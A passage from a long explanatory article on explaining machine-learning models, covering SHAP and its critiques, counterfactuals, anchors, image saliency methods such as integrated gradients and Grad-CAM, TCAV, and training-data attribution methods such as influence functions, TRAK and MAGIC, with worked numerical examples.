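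Lundberg and Lee argue that this rule is the only way of writing an output as a sum of credits that has three properties. The credits must add up to the output (local accuracy). Absent features must get no credit (missingness). If a change to the model makes a feature contribute at least as much as before in every coalition, its credit must not fall (consistency). Gain and split count lack this last property. The rule also has some intuitive appeal. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the first fever-and-cough model and asked them to divide between the two symptoms the 60 points by which a patient's risk of 80 exceeded the average of 20. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives.

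### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Each feature can be in a coalition or out of it, so forty features form about 1.1 trillion coalitions. No lender can evaluate them all for every applicant.

KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples coalitions and estimates the credits by regression. It chooses credits so that, for each sampled coalition, the credits of its members add up as closely as possible to the coalition's expected output minus the starting value. A coalition of s features out of d has the weight

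(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With forty features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.025 and a coalition of twenty less than a trillionth, because very small and very large coalitions reveal most about individual features. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition, so the program forces the fit to match those two exactly.

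The two-feature example shows why this works. A alone raised the output by 0.10 and B alone by 0.30, which leaves 0.20 of the total 0.60 unexplained. These two coalitions have equal weight, so the closest fit adds 0.10 to each credit, which gives 0.20 and 0.40 again. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions always gives the exact Shapley values. If only a sample of coalitions is used, the result is approximate.

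TreeSHAP is exact, but it works only for trees and sums of trees. A program can find the expected output for one coalition by following the applicant down a tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes her branch, and at a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every coalition would take too long, so TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf. It then adds up the credits from all the trees. For d features and T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, the running time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^d. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining an output of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

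At that speed, developers can explain every case in a dataset. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) proposed combining these local explanations into a global explanation of the model. For example, a developer can average the size of each feature's credits to rank the features, or plot the credits for income against income itself. This plot shows how much the credits vary among people with the same income, which a partial dependence curve leaves out.

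### How to leave a feature out

A model that takes forty inputs can't run on three, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside the coalition. *Marginal* averaging draws their values from the data without regard to the known features, while *conditional* averaging draws only from cases that match them. If an applicant is known to be a surgeon, marginal averaging fills in the incomes of all applicants, and conditional averaging fills in the incomes of surgeons.

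The choice can determine the explanation. For example, suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, but x2 is always an exact copy of x1 in the data. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the case to explain.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to x1** | **1** | **0.5** |
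| **Credit to x2** | **0** | **0.5** |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is known. Marginal averaging ignores any information x2 gives about x1, so the expected output stays at 0. Conditional averaging uses that information, which here determines x1, so the expected output is 1.

Now let x2 be an applicant's sex and x1 a type of job that, in this lender's data, only women hold. The marginal credit of 0 for sex is right in that changing only the entry for sex would never change a score. But every woman gets one score and every man another, and a reviewer who saw only the 0 would miss this. The conditional credit of 0.5 reflects the connection between sex and the scores, but a reviewer could wrongly conclude from it that deleting the column for sex would change the scores. Asking whether the model uses an attribute therefore involves two questions, whether the output responds to the input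 and whether scores differ between groups, and a developer can't answer both from a single SHAP value. She can answer the first by changing the entry and rerunning the model, and the second by comparing the groups' scores.

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether to use marginal or conditional averaging. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses a version of the copied-feature example, defends marginal averaging with an argument about causes. Whatever links sex and jobs in the outside world, only the values entered into a program cause its output. To find the effect of one entry, a developer should therefore set it and leave the others as they would otherwise have been, as marginal averaging does. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a practical example from a linear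 model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had a weight of zero, but conditional averaging gave credit to all seven. They warn that the same result in a fairness review could lead people to believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores.

One argument for conditional averaging is that people often want to know about indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A method that gives race no credit there fails to show the influence people are looking for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concluded that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal values were better for finding changes that would alter a model's output, while conditional values recovered more of the relevant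 features in a scientific dataset when the model used only a few of them. The debate continues in fairness research, where *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both versions on US census data.

Both versions also have technical problems. Marginal averaging runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a third feature is the product of the first two, and changing it separately produces inputs for which this is false. The explanation then depends partly on the model's outputs for inputs it never learned to handle.

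For conditional averaging, developers have to estimate how every set of features relates to the rest. Averaging over matching cases in the data fails when exact matches are rare. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, any single feature identifies her, and all her features get equal credit however the model uses them. Better estimates may help, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to produce them with models like TabPFN.

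A developer may not know which version of SHAP she is using. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP approximates them with marginal averages by assuming that features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes this as the default. TreeSHAP originally estimated conditional averages from the trees, but *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that a later version uses marginal averages. A SHAP chart is hard to interpret unless its author states which kind of average it uses.

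Some researchers add knowledge about causes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the requirement to treat equally informative features alike and can count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, if sex influences which job people take, sex comes first and gets all the credit. This is a third answer for the same model and case. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. Both methods need causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

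### Baselines, copies and interactions

Every SHAP value is relative to a baseline, usually the model's average output for some group of people. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk by 0.01 for each extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000. If the group is all past applicants, who earn $28,000 on average, her income gets a SHAP value of −0.02 and appears to help her. If the group is approved applicants, who average $36,000, the value is +0.06 and her income appears to count against her. Both results are correct, but the second is probably more useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know why she was not among the people who got a loan.

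Adding a redundant column also changes the credits. Kumar and colleagues prove this for conditional averaging, and the earlier two-feature example illustrates it. If the model is given a third feature, C, that always equals B, its predictions stay the same, but the credits for A and B change from 0.20 and 0.40 to about 0.23 and 0.18, and C gets another 0.18. B had twice as much credit as A and now has less. B and C together get 0.37, which is less than B had alone. Anyone who ranks features by their SHAP values should therefore look for near-copies first, and perhaps treat them as a single feature.

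The same example contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. A alone adds 0.10 and B alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.60. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and SHAP credits half of it to each feature. Someone who sees only the credits of 0.20 and 0.40 can't tell this model from one in which A always adds 0.20 and B always adds 0.40. Lundberg and colleagues offer *SHAP interaction values*, which show the extra 0.20 separately. These values cover only pairs of features, and a model with forty features has 780 pairs.

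### Objections to SHAP

Kumar and colleagues consider SHAP unsuitable as a general measure of importance, partly because of the problems with missing and copied features. They also object to its rule of dividing a prediction into contributions that add up. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With inputs of 0.5 and 8, the output is 4 and each feature gets 2, although one input is sixteen times as large as the other. Additive contributions reveal little about such a model, though they make sense for one that adds its features.

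Their other objections concern how people use the numbers. A large positive credit for a feature doesn't mean that increasing that feature would raise the output. In their example, a model returns 2 − (x − 1)², and both x and the output average 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and x gets a credit of +2. Any change to x would lower her output, but the credit might lead her to think that raising x would help. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

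In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online workers explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model in each pair had been trained on Los Angeles listings and was less accurate. Workers who saw SHAP values picked the better model 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for workers who saw random numbers presented as explanations. The workers were mostly novices, so developers might gain more from explanations, but the study shows why a fair comparison needs a group that sees fake explanations as well as a group that sees none.

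Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to provably relevant ones. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) say that earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, addressed practical tools that approximate Shapley values, not limits of the values themselves. This understates Kumar and colleagues' critique, because their multiplication example involves no approximation.

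In this kind of argument, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction. A small model with two independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time, shows that a relevant feature can get no credit while an irrelevant one gets some. The model returns 1 whenever x1 is "yes". When x1 is "no", it returns 0 if x2 is "yes" and 4 if x2 is "no". For a case in which both are "yes", x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5. Learning x1 first changes the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and learning it second changes it from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so x1 gets a credit of 0, while x2 gets −0.5. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional averaging give the same credits, so neither avoids the problem.

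SHAP's defenders can reply that its credits are meant to describe how the output came to differ from the average, not to identify what guarantees that output, and that x2 does affect what one would expect before knowing x1. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a loan officer who reads a credit of 0 as "this fact didn't matter".

### InstaSHAP's test

Enouen and Liu's 2025 InstaSHAP paper replies that critics have listed SHAP's failures one by one without finding their common cause, which is interactions between features. It shows that Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved. It also proves that, with conditional averaging, SHAP is fully reliable only if the model has no interactions, where redundancy between correlated features counts as a kind of interaction. Other researchers have proved related limits on what feature attributions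 can reveal about a model.

To test whether SHAP values are trustworthy for a dataset, a developer can train an additive model with one curve per feature, the simplest kind of GAM, on the same data as the complex model. If the additive model matches the complex model's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, the SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If it falls well short, interactions between features matter and the SHAP values probably don't show them.

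Enouen and Liu compared a neural network with a simple additive model on two tabular datasets and one set of photographs. In predicting which kind of tree covers a plot of land, the neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and the additive model 72.4%. Altitude and soil type give overlapping information in this dataset, since some soils occur only at certain altitudes. In predicting hourly demand for rental bikes, the neural network's error was 6.59% of the variance and the additive model's was 17.4%. The additive model did worse largely because the busy hours differ between workdays and weekends. The gap was far larger for photographs of 200 bird species, where the neural network reached 65.0% accuracy and the additive model 33.2%. SHAP values would therefore need some caution for the two tabular datasets and much more for the photographs.

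Additive models with a few interactions did slightly better than the neural networks on both tabular datasets, reaching 82.2% accuracy on tree cover and an error of 6.23% on bikes. Rudin would say that a developer with such a model should use it without SHAP. The test seems most useful for a complex model that is already in use.

Matching the accuracy of boosted trees is not conclusive, because an additive model can do so while relying on different features, as happened with the FICO data. Reproducing the trees' own outputs is a stricter check, but even this can miss the problem caused by copied features. When x2 is a copy of x1, the model that returns x1 is already additive and passes, but conditional averaging still gives half the credit to x2. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theorems, which show that when features are correlated, some additive models still contain interactions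 in the sense that matters for SHAP.

### What would change the output

Credits don't tell an applicant what to do next. A *counterfactual explanation* does so more directly, by describing a similar applicant whom the model would have accepted. For the woman with a score of 0.46 and a cut-off of 0.50, a program searches for the altered application x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.50

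It might find that she would have passed with $2,000 more income or five more months in her job. Developers can use the same search to look for faults. If the smallest change that reverses a decision is applying on a different day of the week, the model is probably faulty.

A developer can check a counterfactual by running the model on x′, which is not possible for a SHAP value. The difficulty is choosing among the many changes that would change the prediction. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can change which counterfactual is nearest. A program may also suggest a change nobody can make, such as becoming younger, so some methods search only among features people can alter.

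*Causal Shapley Values* points out that even these methods usually ignore how one feature affects another. The applicant might earn $2,000 more by changing employers, but her months in the job would then fall to zero, and the model might refuse her again. The counterfactual would then be bad advice, even though it described the model correctly. It also holds only for the current model, which the lender may retrain before she reapplies.

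An *anchor*, a method from the inventors of LIME, is a rule that gives conditions under which changing a person's other features would rarely change the model's output. An example is "if an applicant has arrears on another debt and has been in her job for less than six months, the model refuses her". A program builds the rule one condition at a time. To test the rule, it keeps those conditions fixed, varies the applicant's other features at random, and counts how often the decision stays the same. The rule qualifies if that share reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and the program picks the qualifying rule that covers the most people. Unlike LIME's line, an anchor makes clear which cases it applies to.

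An anchor that held for every possible input, and not just for 100% of a sample, would resemble the guarantees that Huang and Marques-Silva want. Whether a rule reaches 95% depends on how the program varies the other features. If it draws incomes from an unusually poor group of applicants, the model will refuse nearly all of them, and almost any rule will qualify as an anchor for a refusal. Anchors for borderline cases tend to have many conditions and cover few people, because small changes in many features could reverse the decision.

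| Question | Method | Assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model use overall? | Permutation importance | Shuffling one column produces realistic cases | Correlated features each look unimportant |
| How does the output change with a feature, on average? | Partial dependence | The feature can vary independently of the others | Impossible cases distort the curve, or opposite effects cancel |
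| How does the output change with a feature, among realistic cases? | Accumulated local effects | Small steps measured on different people add up to a meaningful curve | Reading the curve as the effect on one person |
| Why this output? | LIME | The model is nearly linear in the chosen neighbourhood | A different width or sample gives different reasons |
| Which entries moved this output from the baseline? | SHAP, marginal averaging | Outputs for unrealistic combinations are meaningful | Taking a credit of 0 as proof that scores don't differ by group |
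| Which facts were informative about this output? | SHAP, conditional averaging | The developer can estimate how the features are related | Concluding that the model reads a feature it ignores |
| What would change the decision? | Counterfactual | The distance measure reflects real effort, and other features stay fixed | Recommending a change that is impossible or has side effects |
| Which facts are enough to keep the decision the same? | Anchor | The sampled variations resemble the cases that the model will meet | Applying the rule to people unlike those in the sample |

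## Explaining a neural network by its inputs and its training data

Most methods for explaining tabular models change a feature and rerun the model. This works best when each feature has a meaning of its own. The income column means the same thing in every row, and an applicant with a different income is still a possible applicant. The pixel at row 80, column 120 may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next, and changing it alone almost never changes the label. A token (a word or piece of a word) carries more meaning than a pixel, but the effect of a token such as "not" depends on the words around it.

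Leaving out pixels or words can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it or a sentence without its verb. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the network's score may then fall simply because the altered input is unnatural. Shapley values, which already require a lot of computation for forty features, require far more here. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, going through the pixels in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

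A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. It can also calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, for all pixels at once.

### Covering part of an image

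Occlusion is the image method closest to the methods used for tables. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A program places a grey square over one corner of the photograph, runs the network and records the probability of the correct label. It then moves the square by a fixed step and runs the network again, until it has covered the whole picture. The drops in probability at each position form a heat map. This takes 625 runs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a square 32 pixels wide and a step of 8 pixels.

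In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the network gave the right label for most positions of a square that covered part of the image. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest learned feature in a late layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. A developer who looked only at the network's internal activity would have wrongly concluded that the lettering mattered most.

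A developer can use occlusion to test whether the output depends on a region being visible, but the test can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one may leave the score unchanged. The grey square used to cover a region is also unfamiliar to the network and adds sharp edges to the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels, but these are just as unfamiliar to the network.

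### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the hundreds of runs with one backward pass. Near a given image I₀, they approximate the score S for a class such as "dog" by a linear function:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes with one input value. Since a colour pixel has three values, the saliency map shows the largest of its three gradients, ignoring the sign. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change to the input would affect the score most.

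These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, although their network had learned only from labels naming what was in each picture. In a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to such labels. A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues had to add a colour-based method to outline the whole object.

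Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that gradients may fluctuate sharply over very small distances. They altered one image so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and the gradients for a single pixel still changed considerably. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute a map, and average over many repetitions:

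M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and n is the number of noisy copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately show how the network classifies. Smoothing certainly makes a map more plausible, but it is unclear whether it also makes the map more faithful. A smoothed map also shows how the score responds on average across noisy versions of the image, rather than how it responds at the image itself.

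Neither map shows how much each pixel contributed to the score. Even how a map looks depends on choices such as whether to ignore the sign of the gradients. A few pixels often have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks almost black unless the program caps those gradients.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that determines the whole output. Take the function

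f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect. A developer could conclude that x is irrelevant, although f would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Networks can saturate in the same way. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "dog", slightly more or less evidence may barely change the score.

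Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x. The credit for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the line between them. In the example, the baseline is 0 and x is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the increase in f.

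Integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and developers can check the approximation by comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′). In the example, five points give 0.8 and 101 points give 0.99. For real networks, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference.

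Like SHAP, the method depends on its baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. For text, the usual baseline sets each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide credit differently from the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is 0 for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat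 subjective.

Integrated gradients measure how much each input contributes to the difference between a network's output and its output on a baseline. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the method showed that a clearly spurious feature, the word "charles", was pushing the output towards "yes or no". In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical credit despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

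The method does not show how inputs work together or what logic the network follows, as its inventors acknowledge. More generally, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a gradient at one point is uninformative, in a precise sense, unless one already knows something about how smooth the function is.

### Grad-CAM and the limits of heat maps

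Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which scan the picture for learned features. For each feature, such a layer produces a *feature map*, a small grid showing where in the picture the feature is active. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a heat map for one class. First, a program calculates a weight for each feature map k by averaging the gradients of the class score over the Z cells of the map:

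αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature k at row i and column j. The program then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

If one feature has a weight of 0.4 and an activation of 5 in a cell, and another has a weight of −0.1 and an activation of 10, the heat map's value in that cell is 2 − 1 = 1. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the heat map is coarse.

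Grad-CAM helps find which region of an image supports one class rather than another. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, its maps for "dog" and "cat" each highlight the correct animal, whereas some sharper gradient methods produce almost the same picture for both. To test whether the maps were faithful, the researchers compared them with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254. This is weak agreement, though better than the 0.168 of guided backpropagation, an older gradient method.

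A map can look sensible even when the network has not recognised the object. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability of almost zero. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but the maps would mislead a developer trying to explain the error.

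In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on the test images, and Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hair. They found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

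The heat maps helped here, but they showed only which region affected the output, not which property of that region mattered. A bright patch on a face could reflect hair length, make-up, skin colour or a surgical mask. The researchers inferred that the network was using gender because it misclassified female doctors and male nurses and because the training images were so unbalanced. To find out which property matters, a developer has to change that property while keeping the rest of the picture the same, or use a method that tests for it directly.

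### Testing for a concept

A zebra's stripes are in the same place as the zebra, so no heat map can separate them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that measures the effect of a concept such as "striped" on a whole class of images. They also had doubts about saliency maps, partly because some maps look similar when the network's weights are random. Their method, TCAV, works as follows:

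1. The developer collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. Some of the experiments needed only about 30 examples.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the *concept activation vector* v.
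4. For each photograph of a zebra, it calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a stands for the activations that photograph x produces, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. In a layer with two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (2, −1). The sensitivity S(x) is then 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

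A random collection of photographs also yields a direction, which could score highly by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They found that "striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines. *FastCAV* (2025) presents a faster way to calculate the directions and reports the same two associations.

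TCAV suits a developer who already suspects that a network relies on some concept, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Programs can look for concepts by grouping similar image segments, but someone still has to inspect and name the groups, as the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes. A high TCAV score also doesn't mean that the concept has a large effect. If stripes raise the zebra score by a tiny amount in 95 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.95. Because the method uses gradients, saturation affects it too, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out.

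More seriously, the vector may not represent the intended concept. If most of the striped examples are shirts, it may partly represent clothing. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can mix several concepts, differ between layers and depend on where in the image the concept appears. In controlled experiments, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a widely used way of calculating the vectors can produce arbitrary scores, even for a model that ignores the concept and should score 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces some of the instability to counting each photograph as either positive or negative. Developers can guard against some of these errors by testing several sets of examples, several layers and a concept that the network should ignore.

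### Influence functions

None of these methods explains how a network came to depend on gender or the word "charles". For that, developers need to know which training examples were responsible. The direct approach is to remove an example, retrain the network and see whether the output changes, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. It calculates what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more. The influence of z on the loss (a measure of error) for a test case is

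I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the network's parameters, and measures how strongly that example pulls on each of them. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. The first term, ∇L(z_test), converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the test case.

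With a single parameter, the gradients might be 2 for the test case and 3 for the training example, and H might be 4. The influence I is then −2 × 3 / 4 = −1.5. Removing one of n examples changes the test loss by about −I/n, so with 1,000 examples the loss would rise by about 0.0015, which means the example was slightly helpful. Papers use different sign conventions. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a helpful example has a positive score.

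A training example's influence on a prediction is different from its similarity to the input. In a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, Koh and Liang found a training image of a seven that made the model less confident about another seven, because the model treated the two images as very different.

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it would take around a million times that many operations. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test). Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. They compute this approximation once for each test case, then combine it with every training example's gradient.

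"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" estimates how removing a training example would change a model's loss on a test example. The paper checked these estimates on a simple model of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. It also reported a match for a small convolutional network, but there the retraining continued from the existing weights instead of starting again. The formula assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks.

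### TRAK and its successors

*TRAK* (2023) made attribution practical for larger networks, including image classifiers and language models such as BERT. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters, uses a formula to approximate the effect of leaving out each training example, and compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors mathematically. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compression can be more harmful, because a developer who saves memory by making the vectors too short may no longer be able to identify the influential examples. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

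Researchers have since scored very large datasets. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar and used it to trace factual statements by language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It compared each statement with all the training passages of interest, from a collection of 365 million, without first filtering them by shared words. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used TRAK to score 80 million training examples by their effect on two language tasks, then used the scores to choose training data for a model with 760 million parameters. It concludes that data has consistent effects on models of different sizes. If so, developers could calculate influence on a small model and use the results to choose data for a large one.

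*MAGIC* (2025) takes a different approach. It gives every training example a weight and calculates the derivative of the final output with respect to those weights, through the entire training process. If w₀ is the original set of weights, the prediction for any other set w is

output(w) ≈ output(w₀) + gradientᵀ(w − w₀)

Setting a training example's weight to zero predicts the effect of removing it. The calculation works backwards through training and needs the network's parameters at every step. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to training data for robots, explains that storing them all would take too much space, so the program saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the steps between them. MAGIC also predicts how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data, which is usually what a developer investigating a released model wants to know. Most earlier methods predict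 the behaviour of a newly trained model instead.

The strongest results come from *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic. It compared each method's predictions with the results of retraining models on subsets of the data, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99, while a simple method that multiplies the training and test gradients, without a Hessian, scored between −0.08 and 0.21. The study did not test stronger checkpoint-based methods, so the comparison somewhat overstates MAGIC's advantage.

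These models had 86 million and 152 million parameters, and the larger is about a fiftieth the size of TrackStar's largest. MAGIC also needs a separate backward calculation for each output it explains, and according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each one takes about as much computation as training the model. Long training runs can also cause numerical problems. In *MathaMAGICal*, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which would multiply it by 54 to 147 over 1,000 steps.

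### What an influence score leaves open

Attribution scores can direct a developer to training examples worth reading, but they don't establish what the network learned from those examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier tests on language models for not checking whether high-scoring examples have the property in question. For instance, if a model gives bad medical advice in French, the top examples might score highly because they are in French, not because they contain bad advice. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any differentiable measure of behaviour, so a developer could ask which examples strengthened a particular concept, if she can measure that concept well.

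Repetition also makes attribution harder. If a thousand documents state the same false claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they may account for the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy and distractors both lower the performance of attribution methods. A developer should therefore search for near-copies of a high-scoring document and test them as a group.

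Even a good ranking of training examples may not help a developer fix the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting examples or giving them more weight. The paper compares both interventions with rewriting the responses in the same examples. Before cleaning a large dataset, a developer could try all three interventions on a smaller model and check whether the unwanted behaviour disappears.

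The results also depend on the choice of attribution method. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes one copy of a model more likely to produce a given text and another copy less likely, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two. This is a reasonable definition of influence, but it does not measure what would happen if an example were missing from the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a desired claim about the data and ignore negative results from the others. A developer who says that certain documents caused a behaviour should therefore report every method she tried.

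## Explaining a language model by its internal activity and its stated reasoning

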